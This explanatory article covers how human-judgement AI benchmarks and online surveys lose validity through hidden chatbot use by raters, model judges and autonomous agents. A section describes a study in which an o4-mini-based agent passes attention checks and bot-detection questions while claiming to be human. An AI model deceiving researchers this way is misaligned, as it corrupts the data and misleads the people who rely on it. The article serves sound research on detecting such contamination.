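# How human-judgement benchmarks lose validity as models replace or assist human raters

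## What human-judgement benchmarks measure and what makes them valid

A benchmark is a fixed procedure for scoring AI systems so that people can compare them. A program can do the scoring when a task has one correct result, as in arithmetic. But much of what people want from a language model has no single correct result, such as a clear explanation, a safe reply to a delicate request, or a slide deck that a manager would accept, so evaluators ask people to judge it. A human-judgement benchmark is an evaluation whose scores come from people's ratings, preferences or labels, or from a model meant to reproduce them. The people who give the judgements are called raters, and they may be crowd workers, hired experts or volunteer voters.

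Developers cite these scores when they release a system, and buyers consult them when they choose one. But language models can now produce a plausible rating in seconds, so a score taken for human judgement may be based partly or wholly on model ratings. How much harm this does depends on what human ratings could establish before models were involved.

### The main forms

In a pairwise preference test, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Arena, a public website that ranks language models, works this way. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes. The site reveals the names after the vote and, as Arena's *FAQ* explains, counts only votes from before that moment. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons in which each system i has a strength β_i and

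P(i beats j) = exp(β_i) / (exp(β_i) + exp(β_j)).

The ranking gives each model the strength score that best fits the recorded votes, with a margin of error. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code the site released when it was called LMArena, OpenAI's o3 scores 1079 (range 1073 to 1086) and ChatGPT-4o scores 1078 (range 1071 to 1085). The ranges overlap almost entirely, so those votes cannot settle which of the two models people prefer.

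Rubric grading replaces the comparison with a list of criteria and a scale. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) graded work that people had produced with a chatbot. One task was to write a message applying for a sales job. The message had to refer to the job description, address "Dr. Rogers", carry the signature "J. Doe" and read as if a person had written it. Each submission received 1 to 5 points on four dimensions. OpenAI's GPT-5 did the main grading, and three people graded a subsample as a check. Much was left to taste even with written criteria, as the people's scores correlated with one another at only about 0.30 across the tasks (1 would be a perfect correlation).

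When raters label subjective properties, they assign each item a category, such as toxic or harmless. In the DICES dataset, for example, 123 raters labelled 350 chatbot conversations for safety on 16 dimensions. Evaluators usually keep only the most frequent label for each item and count how often a system matches it. Korn and Welty (2026) point out in *Building better AI benchmarks* that this loses information about disagreement, because a comment that barely half of the raters find toxic gets the same label as one that nearly all of them do.

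Expert comparison of work products is the most expensive form of human-judgement benchmark. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations and uses raters who work in them. It is the best example for following a single item from start to finish.

### One item from prompt to score

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on professional tasks such as a revenue forecast, which a retail executive on the project named as typical. For each task, an experienced professional writes the request, attaches any reference files and supplies a finished version of the work. Other experts review the task, on average five times, and the writer revises it. The evaluators then give the request and files to a model three times and collect a deliverable each time.

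Experts from the same occupation receive the request, the files and the unlabelled deliverables, and rank the deliverables. Each comparison is a win, a tie or a loss for the model against the human professional's version, and the shares of wins and ties are the score. Three experts judge each of the model's three attempts, so the forecast produces nine comparisons for that model. The benchmark's 220 public tasks produce 1,980 comparisons per model, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the 2025 study, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons.

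The raters also wrote down their reasons, which show that the win rate mixes correctness with presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to inspect its own files for layout errors and gave it somewhat better tooling, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A win rate like this can show which document a professional would rather receive, but it doesn't measure correct calculation alone.

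### Reliability, validity and shared mistakes

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements or different raters give the same result. Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, which in these benchmarks is a conclusion about the judgements people would make.

Reliability is the easier of the two to check, because it needs only a second rating. On GDPval, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed more experts the deliverables from tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional, about 23% of the new ratings preferred GPT-5's version. These experts were experienced professionals who spent an hour or more on a comparison, so crowd workers who spend two minutes are unlikely to agree much more often.

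Validity is harder to establish than reliability, and high agreement among raters does not prove it. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. If the evaluator settles the dispute by telling everyone to check only the eligibility rules, five raters will agree perfectly and the reliability figure will look excellent, but the chatbot will still mislead applicants. The original disagreement was more informative than this agreement because it revealed the missing deadline.

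The same problem arises even without a bad instruction. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) discusses the word "helpful". (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on raters' preferences.) One rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each may apply their own definition consistently, so asking them again next month will not expose the problem. An evaluator has to compare how different groups respond to the same items, or interview the raters about what they thought they were judging.

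### Agreement beyond chance

The most common measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters, or a rater and a model judge, give the same label. A model judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs in place of a rater. Raw agreement can overstate reliability, as the following invented example shows. A human and a model judge each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail.

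| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 66 + 16 = 82 answers, so raw agreement is 82%. But the human passes 70% of the answers and the judge 80%, and two raters with such generous habits would often agree by accident. If each handed out verdicts at random at those rates, both would pass an answer with probability 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 and both would fail it with probability 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. Chance agreement is therefore 62%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the two have covered:

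kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.82 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.53.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is much more common than the others. If a human passed 70 of 100 answers, a judge that passed all 100 without reading them would have 70% raw agreement with the human but a kappa of 0.

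Kappa values around 0.5 are common when people make interpretive judgements. When Morabito and colleagues asked three annotators to label chat messages as collaborative or directive, the annotators' agreement was 0.51 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. The researchers' model reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 against the human labels on the same task.

Kappa doesn't show the direction of disagreement. Of the 18 disputed answers in the table, the judge passes 14 that the human fails and fails only 4 that the human passes, but kappa combines both kinds of dispute into one number. It also doesn't show whether the judge or the human is right, since the human may have been careless with some of the 14.

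### Errors must not take sides

A comparison between two systems can still be valid when raters make large errors, as long as those errors don't favour one of the systems.

Let q_A be the share of system A's answers that deserve a pass. A rater passes a deserving answer with probability h and an undeserving one with probability f. The pass rate that the evaluator observes for A is

p_A = h·q_A + f·(1 − q_A).

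If h and f are the same for system B, subtracting the two pass rates gives

p_A − p_B = (h − f)·(q_A − q_B).

As long as the rater passes good answers more often than bad ones, the errors shrink the gap between the systems but don't change which one scores higher. If we treat the human's verdicts in the 100-answer table as correct, the judge has h = 66/70 ≈ 0.94 and f = 14/30 ≈ 0.47. The factor h − f is about 0.48, so a real gap of ten percentage points would show up as a little under five. The smaller gap is harder to detect, but an evaluator can compensate by rating more answers.

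Suppose the same 100 answers come from two equally good systems, 50 from each, and the human passes 35 of each system's answers. If the judge's mistakes fall evenly, with 7 undeserved passes and 2 undeserved fails for each system, the judge passes 40 of 50 answers from both and correctly rates them as equal. But if 12 of the 14 undeserved passes go to system A, perhaps because the judge is biased towards its style, the judge passes 45 of A's answers (90%) and 35 of B's (70%). Every figure in the table stays the same, including raw agreement at 82% and kappa at 0.53, but the evaluation now shows a false gap of 20 points. Rating more answers with the same bias would not remove the gap and would make it look more certain.

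The condition applies only to comparisons. Evenly spread errors still distort absolute scores. In the fair version of the example, both systems score 80%, but the human would have given them 70%.

Evaluators try to meet the condition by blinding, which means hiding from the rater which system produced each output. Morabito and colleagues argue that because their message classifier had no information about which experimental group a message came from, its errors could blur differences between groups but not create them. But if one group writes shorter messages, as happened on one of their tasks, and the classifier is worse at short messages, its errors will fall unevenly across the groups and could create a difference, even without group labels. Blinding was also incomplete on GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left the style unchanged. OpenAI's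 models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so an expert who favoured one model could have recognised its work.

### Human ratings were imperfect to begin with

These problems predate model judges. Three recent studies show different ways in which the human judgements used for comparison can be weak.

The most basic problem is that evaluators ask too few people. According to Korn and Welty, most researchers settle for one to five raters per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to test how many ratings an evaluator needs to tell a better model from a worse one, with the budget defined as the number of items (N) times the number of ratings per item (K). For each item, the simulator draws a distribution of human responses, modelled on real datasets. Both the reference labels and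 model A's answers come from this distribution, so A perfectly imitates the human population. Model B's answers come from the same distribution mixed with random noise, which makes B worse by construction. Pandita and colleagues repeated each simulation 1,000 times and compared the results with a scenario in which the two models were interchangeable.

The answer depends on the metric. Accuracy here means matching the most frequent human label. Total variation compares the full spread of responses, so a 60–40 split counts as different from a 95–5 split. The table covers three value-laden datasets at a noise share of 30%. It gives the smallest budget at which the difference between the models reached conventional statistical significance, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

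| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensiveness, 21 countries) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

An evaluator measuring majority-vote accuracy should usually use more items and keep the number of raters per item low. Measuring the range of opinion takes far more raters per item than the usual handful. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) add in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even the few existing test sets with several separate ratings per item do not have enough.

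The raters behind these numbers disagree considerably. The parameters that Pandita and colleagues fitted to DICES imply that two randomly chosen raters would give a conversation the same label about 51% of the time, compared with about 46% by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.10. The fit is approximate, but nothing suggests that a better one would show consensus.

The optimal designs should not be taken literally. With 1,000 ratings in total and 120 per item, only about eight comments get rated, which may be enough to separate two simulated models but is far too few to represent what people write online. Pandita and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not checked their results on newly collected data, because the experiment would exceed their budget. The simulation also deals only with reliability and assumes that every rating sincerely reflects what the rater thinks.

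Ghafouri and colleagues dispute that assumption. They argue that some preference labels record no preference, citing decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. Their evidence comes from two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which raters scored items on a 100-point scale. They looked for pairs of very similar items scored by the same rater and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. One rater saw the greeting "Hello" with the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems harm ratings of 100 and 0.

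Ghafouri and colleagues classified the causes of 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM with exactly identical content. They attributed 25 to the absence of any preference, 14 to opinions the rater had formed on the spot, 4 to misreading or confusion about the task, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. The 25 cases are 57% of a small set selected for inconsistency, so they do not show that most preference labels reflect no real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to have stable preferences when two answers differ clearly in quality.

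Rater errors are more troubling for benchmarks when they lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this link between inconsistency and leniency could be mechanical, since a rater who calls nearly everything extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent. The stricter raters are also not necessarily right. But errors that cancel out would not produce this pattern. If the same raters judge every system, shared leniency need not distort the ranking. It does bias any absolute claim, such as "this model is harmless in 95% of cases", and it distorts the ranking too if one system happens to get more of the lenient raters.

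Morabito and colleagues found an influence specific to particular systems, which violates the condition. They gave each of 162 participants one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. Participants first read a page introducing their model. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model from the same family for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. Participants then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating an image, writing the job message and inventing funny acronyms.

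The description of the model affected participants' ratings before they had typed anything. People who expected the stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while people who expected the weaker one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of participants' work rose with the model's true capability, and the description had no significant effect on it. The change in participants' impressions over the session was not significantly related to the quality of their work (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on two questionnaires), but it was related to whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50).

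The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. The quality scores came from a grader that correlated with human raters at only about 0.30, and noise tends to push a coefficient towards zero. "Met my expectations" is also close in meaning to "my impression improved", although Morabito and colleagues asked about the two at different moments and on different scales. Still, the quality scores distinguished stronger from weaker models, so noise cannot fully explain the contrast. The participants believed they knew which model they were using, whereas Arena voters do not. The result therefore counts most heavily against satisfaction surveys and in-product ratings, and against blind votes only to the extent that voters can recognise a model by its style.

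Human ratings were never a gold standard. Evaluators used them to compare systems in the hope that raters' errors had little to do with which system they were judging. That is harder to assume when a rater's opinion comes from a language model, which may be related to one of the systems being tested. Models enter the judgement in three ways. In undisclosed AI use, a rater consults a model for a judgement that the evaluator takes to be the rater's own. In assisted rating, the evaluator openly gives the rater a model's suggestion, critique or evidence, which can pull the rater's judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In replacement, a model judge takes the rater's place, and the evaluator needs to test whether the substitution is justified.

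## How often paid raters consult a chatbot without saying so

Crowd platforms usually pay by the task, so workers who finish sooner earn more per hour. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. They paid $1 per summary and expected each to take four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. A worker who gets the summary from a chatbot and submits it after one minute earns $60 an hour. Raters can take the same shortcut by pasting two answers into a chatbot and asking which is better.

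A worker who uses a chatbot loses payment only if a researcher notices and acts. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly from natural language processing. One hundred of them had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, most often to evaluate model outputs. Of those, 44 had seen answers they believed a model had written, usually judging by a suspicious writing style or an implausibly fast finish. Among the 44, 38.6% rejected submissions and 15.9% withheld payment, while 29.5% took no action against the workers. Researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience reported seeing such answers more often (60%), so some of the others may have missed them. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

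### Estimates from written answers

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research (2025)* distinguishes participants who use a model for parts of a task from agents that complete a study with little or no human oversight. Researchers dispute how common such agents are. Estimates of how many participants consult a model themselves also vary widely, mainly because each method counts something different.

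The early estimates relied on classifiers trained to recognise model-written text. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had Mechanical Turk workers summarise abstracts around 1 June 2023. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an older study and on 320 that ChatGPT produced from the same abstracts. They then applied it to 46 new summaries from 44 workers. The classifier labelled 21 as synthetic at the usual 50% threshold and 15 at a 98% threshold, which gives the study's estimate of 33–46%. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals stretch from 20% to 61%. According to keystroke logs, workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human, which lends it some support.

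A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, and again estimated that about a third used a model (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). In a follow-up with 720 workers, the estimate fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image, which prevented copying.

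Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Their figures are also a poor guide to crowd work in general, because both used summarisation, which was chosen for being laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed Prolific workers for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), and 34% said they had used a model to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to Zulkey's *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (2024), the sample had around 800 people, of whom about a quarter used such tools sometimes and fewer than 10% very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, and many used a chatbot when they found the instructions unclear. Paying workers more or slowing them down would therefore remove only some of their motives.

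Self-reports can miss a lot of chatbot use. In the Prolific follow-up, 31 workers finished impossibly fast or pasted in leftover text from ChatGPT's interface, and only 11 of them admitted using it. But the 34% figure can also overstate the problem, because it includes people who used a model once and wrote everything else themselves.

In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) recorded keystrokes in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025, with 928 participants in total. Their software flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of the answer, and the researchers then checked by hand whether each flagged participant could have typed the answer. About 9% of participants submitted text they did not appear to have typed, despite measures to deter AI use.

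Keystrokes can show that someone didn't type an answer, but not where the text came from. The preprint of the keystroke study described the 9% as AI-assisted, while the published version allows for "other forms of outsourced responding". The flagged participants outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations, yet they answered questionnaire scales less consistently. A good written answer is therefore weak evidence that the same person rated carefully.

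All these estimates concern writing, whereas most benchmark raters choose a label or a score. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a multiple-choice answer gives text detectors too little text to analyse. Keystroke logging is also weak here, since a rater can ask a chatbot on a phone and then click "B".

### Matching chat histories with submissions

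Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (October 2026) by examining the chatbot conversations themselves. Their study is the largest and most direct measurement so far. They invited people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and who had donated their chat histories to an earlier project, to upload their Prolific records. Usable records came from 408 people and covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

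For each submission, the researchers looked for ChatGPT messages that the worker sent between starting and finishing the study. They found such messages for 12,564 submissions (1.76%). A timing match alone is weak evidence, because many people have a chatbot open for other reasons. The researchers therefore used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially added to an answer the study asked for, based on the conversations. The model classified 7,100 submissions this way, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The researchers detected no increase in this rate over the three years.

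Yet 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT in this way at least once. The two figures are compatible because the workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each. Someone who consults a chatbot on one submission in a thousand has an 83% chance of doing so at least once in 1,750, so a high share of very active workers will have used one even if they rarely do. Only 13.5% of the workers had help on 2% or more of their submissions.

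The 21 heaviest ChatGPT users, 5% of the workers, made 64.1% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate of assistance falls to 0.40%. These figures imply that the 21 made roughly 82,000 submissions in total and used ChatGPT for about 5.5% of them. An evaluator who happens to hire several of these workers could see a rate well above 1%.

In the same study, 55.1% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions involved something subjective or personal, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation, and 52.6% involved answers from a fixed set of options or values, such as ratings and multiple-choice questions. (A submission could count in several categories.) So people do ask chatbots for opinions and ratings, and each of these two categories accounted for about 0.5% of all submissions. The subjective category combines evaluations with autobiographical answers, so there is no separate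 rate for people rating AI outputs.

The 1% figure may overstate the share of ratings made by a model in the observed histories, because Sehgal and colleagues counted a whole submission as assisted even if ChatGPT helped with only one answer. 40% of the assisted submissions contained a single exchange. Sehgal and colleagues also counted assistance that the study allowed, which is not undisclosed AI use.

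Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others, so workers risked little money by using AI. Sehgal and colleagues manually checked 73 assisted submissions that the classifier had flagged as coming from studies that banned AI, and confirmed the ban in 61. One worker had withdrawn their submission, and researchers paid for the other 60. With such a small sample, the true rejection rate could still be as high as about 5%. The researchers who paid may also not have known that the workers had used AI.

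### How far the 1% can be trusted

Using a model as the classifier adds limited uncertainty to the overall rate. The lead author labelled a random sample of 100 submissions that overlapped with ChatGPT messages, and agreed with the classifier on 88 of them (Cohen's kappa 0.76). If the sample is typical, the true rate would be about 0.8% if every disagreement were a false alarm, and about 1.2% if every one were a missed case. Counting every overlap as assistance would give only 1.76%. The 68.4% figure is more sensitive to classifier errors, because one false alarm among thousands of submissions is enough to count a worker as a user.

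Of the 408 workers, 76.5% used another AI service, such as Gemini or Claude, more than once a month, and the researchers had no histories from those services. The true rate for this group could therefore be higher than 1%. But the study included only weekly ChatGPT users, who probably consult chatbots more than other workers do. Sehgal and colleagues don't know which of these biases is larger.

People who donate their chat logs may also be less likely to have secretly used a chatbot on paid studies. At the second stage, workers who shared their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't. The invitation didn't mention chat histories, which makes it less likely that workers declined to avoid having the two records compared. But most of the selection had happened earlier, when only 767 of 2,884 eligible people completed the first study and donated their chat histories. The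 two groups may also have differed in how often they used ChatGPT on paid studies, even though their overall use was similar.

In a separate survey, Sehgal and colleagues recruited 2,500 Prolific workers without regard to AI use and asked some of them directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. 11.3% said yes. The others took part in a list experiment, in which respondents report how many statements on a list are true of them without revealing which ones. Only some of their lists included the statement about using AI, and comparing the average counts with and without it gave an estimate of 14.2%. The difference between 11.3% and 14.2% was not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that embarrassment kept workers from admitting AI use.

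Both figures look low, however. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, and if those weekly users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the whole sample should have used it on a study. The two groups may differ, but people may also forget asking ChatGPT a single question two years ago. Zhang, Xu and Alvero's 34% comes from the same platform but a narrower question about open-ended answers, which suggests that survey estimates depend considerably on wording and sample.

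The study is not representative of all crowd work. It covers a single platform with a good reputation for data quality, and Xu and Malkin (2026) found a contrast between Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Rates also differ by task, and an average of 1% across 127,000 studies can easily include some with much higher rates. Lin's review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work.

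### Contractors who rate for AI companies

AI developers also hire contractors to judge their models' answers, often through specialised agencies. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, that agencies had dismissed people from OpenAI projects for using AI in this work. He spoke to three contractors on such projects and obtained internal documents, including one indicating that the projects can involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor, who admitted using AI as "a little boost", showed Cox what they described as a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work.

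The documents also show that the rule is hard to enforce. The people who review contractors' work may not use AI or AI-detection software, which the documents describe as unreliable. Reviewers look for patterns such as repetitive wording and very fast completion, and they must not tell contractors what made them suspicious. Mercor, an agency that employed two of Cox's sources, told him that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

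The report gives no rate. One contractor said that "tons" of people out of thousands had been caught, but that can't be turned into a percentage, and dismissals count only the people reviewers caught. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often expert contractors use AI when they rate model outputs.

The 1% from Prolific is a poor estimate of chatbot use among contractors. They risk losing a job rather than the payment for one task, which should make them less likely than crowd workers to use a chatbot. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports pay above $50 an hour on some assignments, so contractors may have a good deal to lose. But on Prolific, the odds of AI assistance were higher for better-paid and longer submissions, and expert ratings, such as those on GDPval, are often both. Only a measurement could show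 which effect matters more.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Banning AI therefore does not guarantee that ratings reflect honest judgement.

### The effect on a comparison of two systems

The harm to a benchmark depends on how many ratings come from a model and on how that model's preferences differ from people's. Let p be the share of ratings that raters copied from a model. Let g_H be the gap between systems A and B in the ratings that people make themselves, and g_M the gap in the model's ratings, both in percentage points. A positive gap favours A. If copying is equally likely on every item, the measured gap is the weighted average

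measured gap = (1 − p)·g_H + p·g_M.

Suppose that people's ratings favour A by 4 points and the model's favour B by 10, perhaps because the model gives higher scores to B's writing style. The measured gap is then 4(1 − p) − 10p = 4 − 14p. It reaches zero at p = 4/14, or about 29%, and beyond that point the benchmark ranks B above A. The table applies the formula to rates from the studies above and includes a model that scores the two systems equally.

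| Share of copied ratings | Measured gap if the model sees no difference | Measured gap if the model favours B by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Sehgal and colleagues) | 3.96 | 3.86 |
| 9% (Asher and colleagues) | 3.64 | 2.74 |
| 33% (Mechanical Turk, low estimate) | 2.68 | −0.62 |
| 46% (Mechanical Turk, high estimate) | 2.16 | −2.44 |

The last three rates come from written answers, so the table shows what would happen if raters copied judgements as often as those workers outsourced text. At 1%, copying would have little effect on average. Even a model that chose B every time, a gap of 100 points, could reverse the ranking only if people favoured A by about one point or less. The sampling error from GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model is at least that large.

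If the model's ratings show no difference, 10% contamination shrinks the measured gap by a tenth. Asher and colleagues found the same reduction in effect size when they simulated the contamination rate they had observed. The number of ratings needed to detect an effect is proportional to the inverse square of the effect's size, so an effect at 90% of its original size needs 1/0.9² ≈ 1.23 times as many ratings, or 23% more. Asher and colleagues put the increase at up to 30%.

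Contamination can also enlarge a gap if the model's ratings favour the same system as people's do, but more strongly. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which 4.4% assistance inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. Under the formula, a shift of that size would require the model's answers to differ from people's by about 52 points.

The formula assumes that raters are equally likely to consult the model on every item. Zhang, Pang and colleagues call this a naive strategy, in which the rater gives an honest judgement with some probability and otherwise copies a model or answers at random. They consider it more common than elaborate schemes, such as forming a judgement and then combining it with the model's. But raters could easily copy more often on difficult items, which can do much more damage.

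Suppose that people see no difference between A and B on 80% of the items but favour A by 20 points on the hardest 20%. The overall gap is again 4 points. If raters copy half of their judgements on the hard items and none on the easy ones, only 10% of all ratings are copied. If the model rates A and B equally, the measured gap falls to 2 points. The copying removes half of the gap, whereas the same amount spread evenly across the items would remove a tenth.

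Copying from a chatbot can also make a benchmark look more reliable, even though its ratings contain less human judgement. By the estimate above, two DICES raters would agree on a label about 51% of the time. Suppose a third of the ratings came from one model that always gave the same answer for a given item. Both ratings in a random pair would then be copies 11% of the time, and those pairs would always agree. If the model agreed with people as often as they agree with one another, raw agreement would rise to about 56%.

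An evaluator can estimate g_M cheaply by asking several popular chatbots to rate the same items. If the chatbots favour the same system as the human raters, evenly spread copying won't change the winner. If they favour the other system, the formula gives the share of copied ratings that would reverse the result. The evaluator can't use the chatbots' ratings to determine what share of the hired raters' ratings were actually copied.

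## Autonomous agents posing as people, and the checks against hidden AI use

A person who copies ratings from a chatbot still has to open each task and submit an answer, which limits how many ratings they can copy. An autonomous agent is software that uses a model to complete a whole rating task or survey without a person, so it removes that limit. Most research on such agents concerns opinion surveys, but evaluators recruit raters from some of the same platforms, and choosing the better of two answers is no harder for software than filling in a questionnaire.

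### Westwood's synthetic respondent

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested a program, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, that completes online surveys by itself. For each survey, the program received an invented identity, including age, education level, income and home state, and it kept a record of its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. Westwood repeated each main experiment 300 times, using a new identity each time.

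The best-known result is the program's 99.8% pass rate on attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer that researchers use to catch people who aren't reading. It answered 20 of them 300 times each and made 10 errors in 6,000 trials. It also did well on questions meant to expose software. It never claimed to have visited the moon, and it declined 97.7% of tasks that a model can do but most people can't, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. When asked to type one number if it was human and another if it was a language model, it always typed the human one.

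The program did not imitate people perfectly. It named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for ordinary respondents, and it never agreed with two statements on a questionnaire about wanting to cause chaos.

Westwood also took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,599 respondents on average, and calculated that 10 to 52 synthetic respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead. The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark. If system A leads system B by 808 votes to 792, 17 extra votes for B put it in front. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would first have to create accounts and get the panel to select them. His experiments show what an agent can do once it has access to a survey, but they don't measure how many agents take part in real surveys.

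### Whether agents are already taking part

Westwood and Frederick (2026) addressed that question in a letter to the same journal, PNAS, arguing that AI contamination of surveys is "real and substantial". In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) describe the letter as an initial single-platform audit that used typing speed and pasting to detect AI. Both an agent and a person who pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot can trigger those signals, so the audit is better evidence of AI use in general than of autonomous agents.

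Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots might already have entered one of their own datasets from Prolific, because the response times looked unusual. Chetverikov (2026) replied in a letter, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, that unusual response times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that their markers were insufficient, but they still consider online studies vulnerable.

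Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood treats three different problems as one. People may use a model to help with their answers, they may give an agent a survey link and have it complete the survey, or an agent may hold an account on a managed panel and take surveys repeatedly with no person involved. The last requires a credible account history and avoiding the platform's checks for coordinated activity. They say that Westwood demonstrated an agent completing a survey from a link but drew conclusions about agents surviving inside panels, which nobody in the exchange had tested. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code and that Westwood and Frederick did not provide their questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis.

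PNAS rejected this reply on 22 May 2026, and its authors then published it as submitted. They disclose that one of them, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific and that Rothschild previously advised the company. Their distinction is sound regardless of these ties, because each problem needs different evidence and a different remedy. Their claim that the methods for reducing AI assistance are "well established" is less convincing. In the experiment they cite, by Veselovsky and colleagues including Gordon and Rothschild, an estimated 15.9% of workers still used a model under one of the strict conditions.

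Gordon also led *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a study that looked for agents directly among 5,200 respondents recruited through 13 channels on 10 platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), which describes the channels as 13 companies, reports that the detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve providers and about 16% of 400 from the thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that the researchers ran through the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the tool had mostly caught old-fashioned scripted bots.

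Prolific funded the study and built the tool. In a pilot test, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With samples that small, it could miss about 2% of responses from those systems, and the pilot did not measure the miss rate for agents of other designs. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released the tool. Both sides of the dispute rely partly on software that their critics can't inspect.

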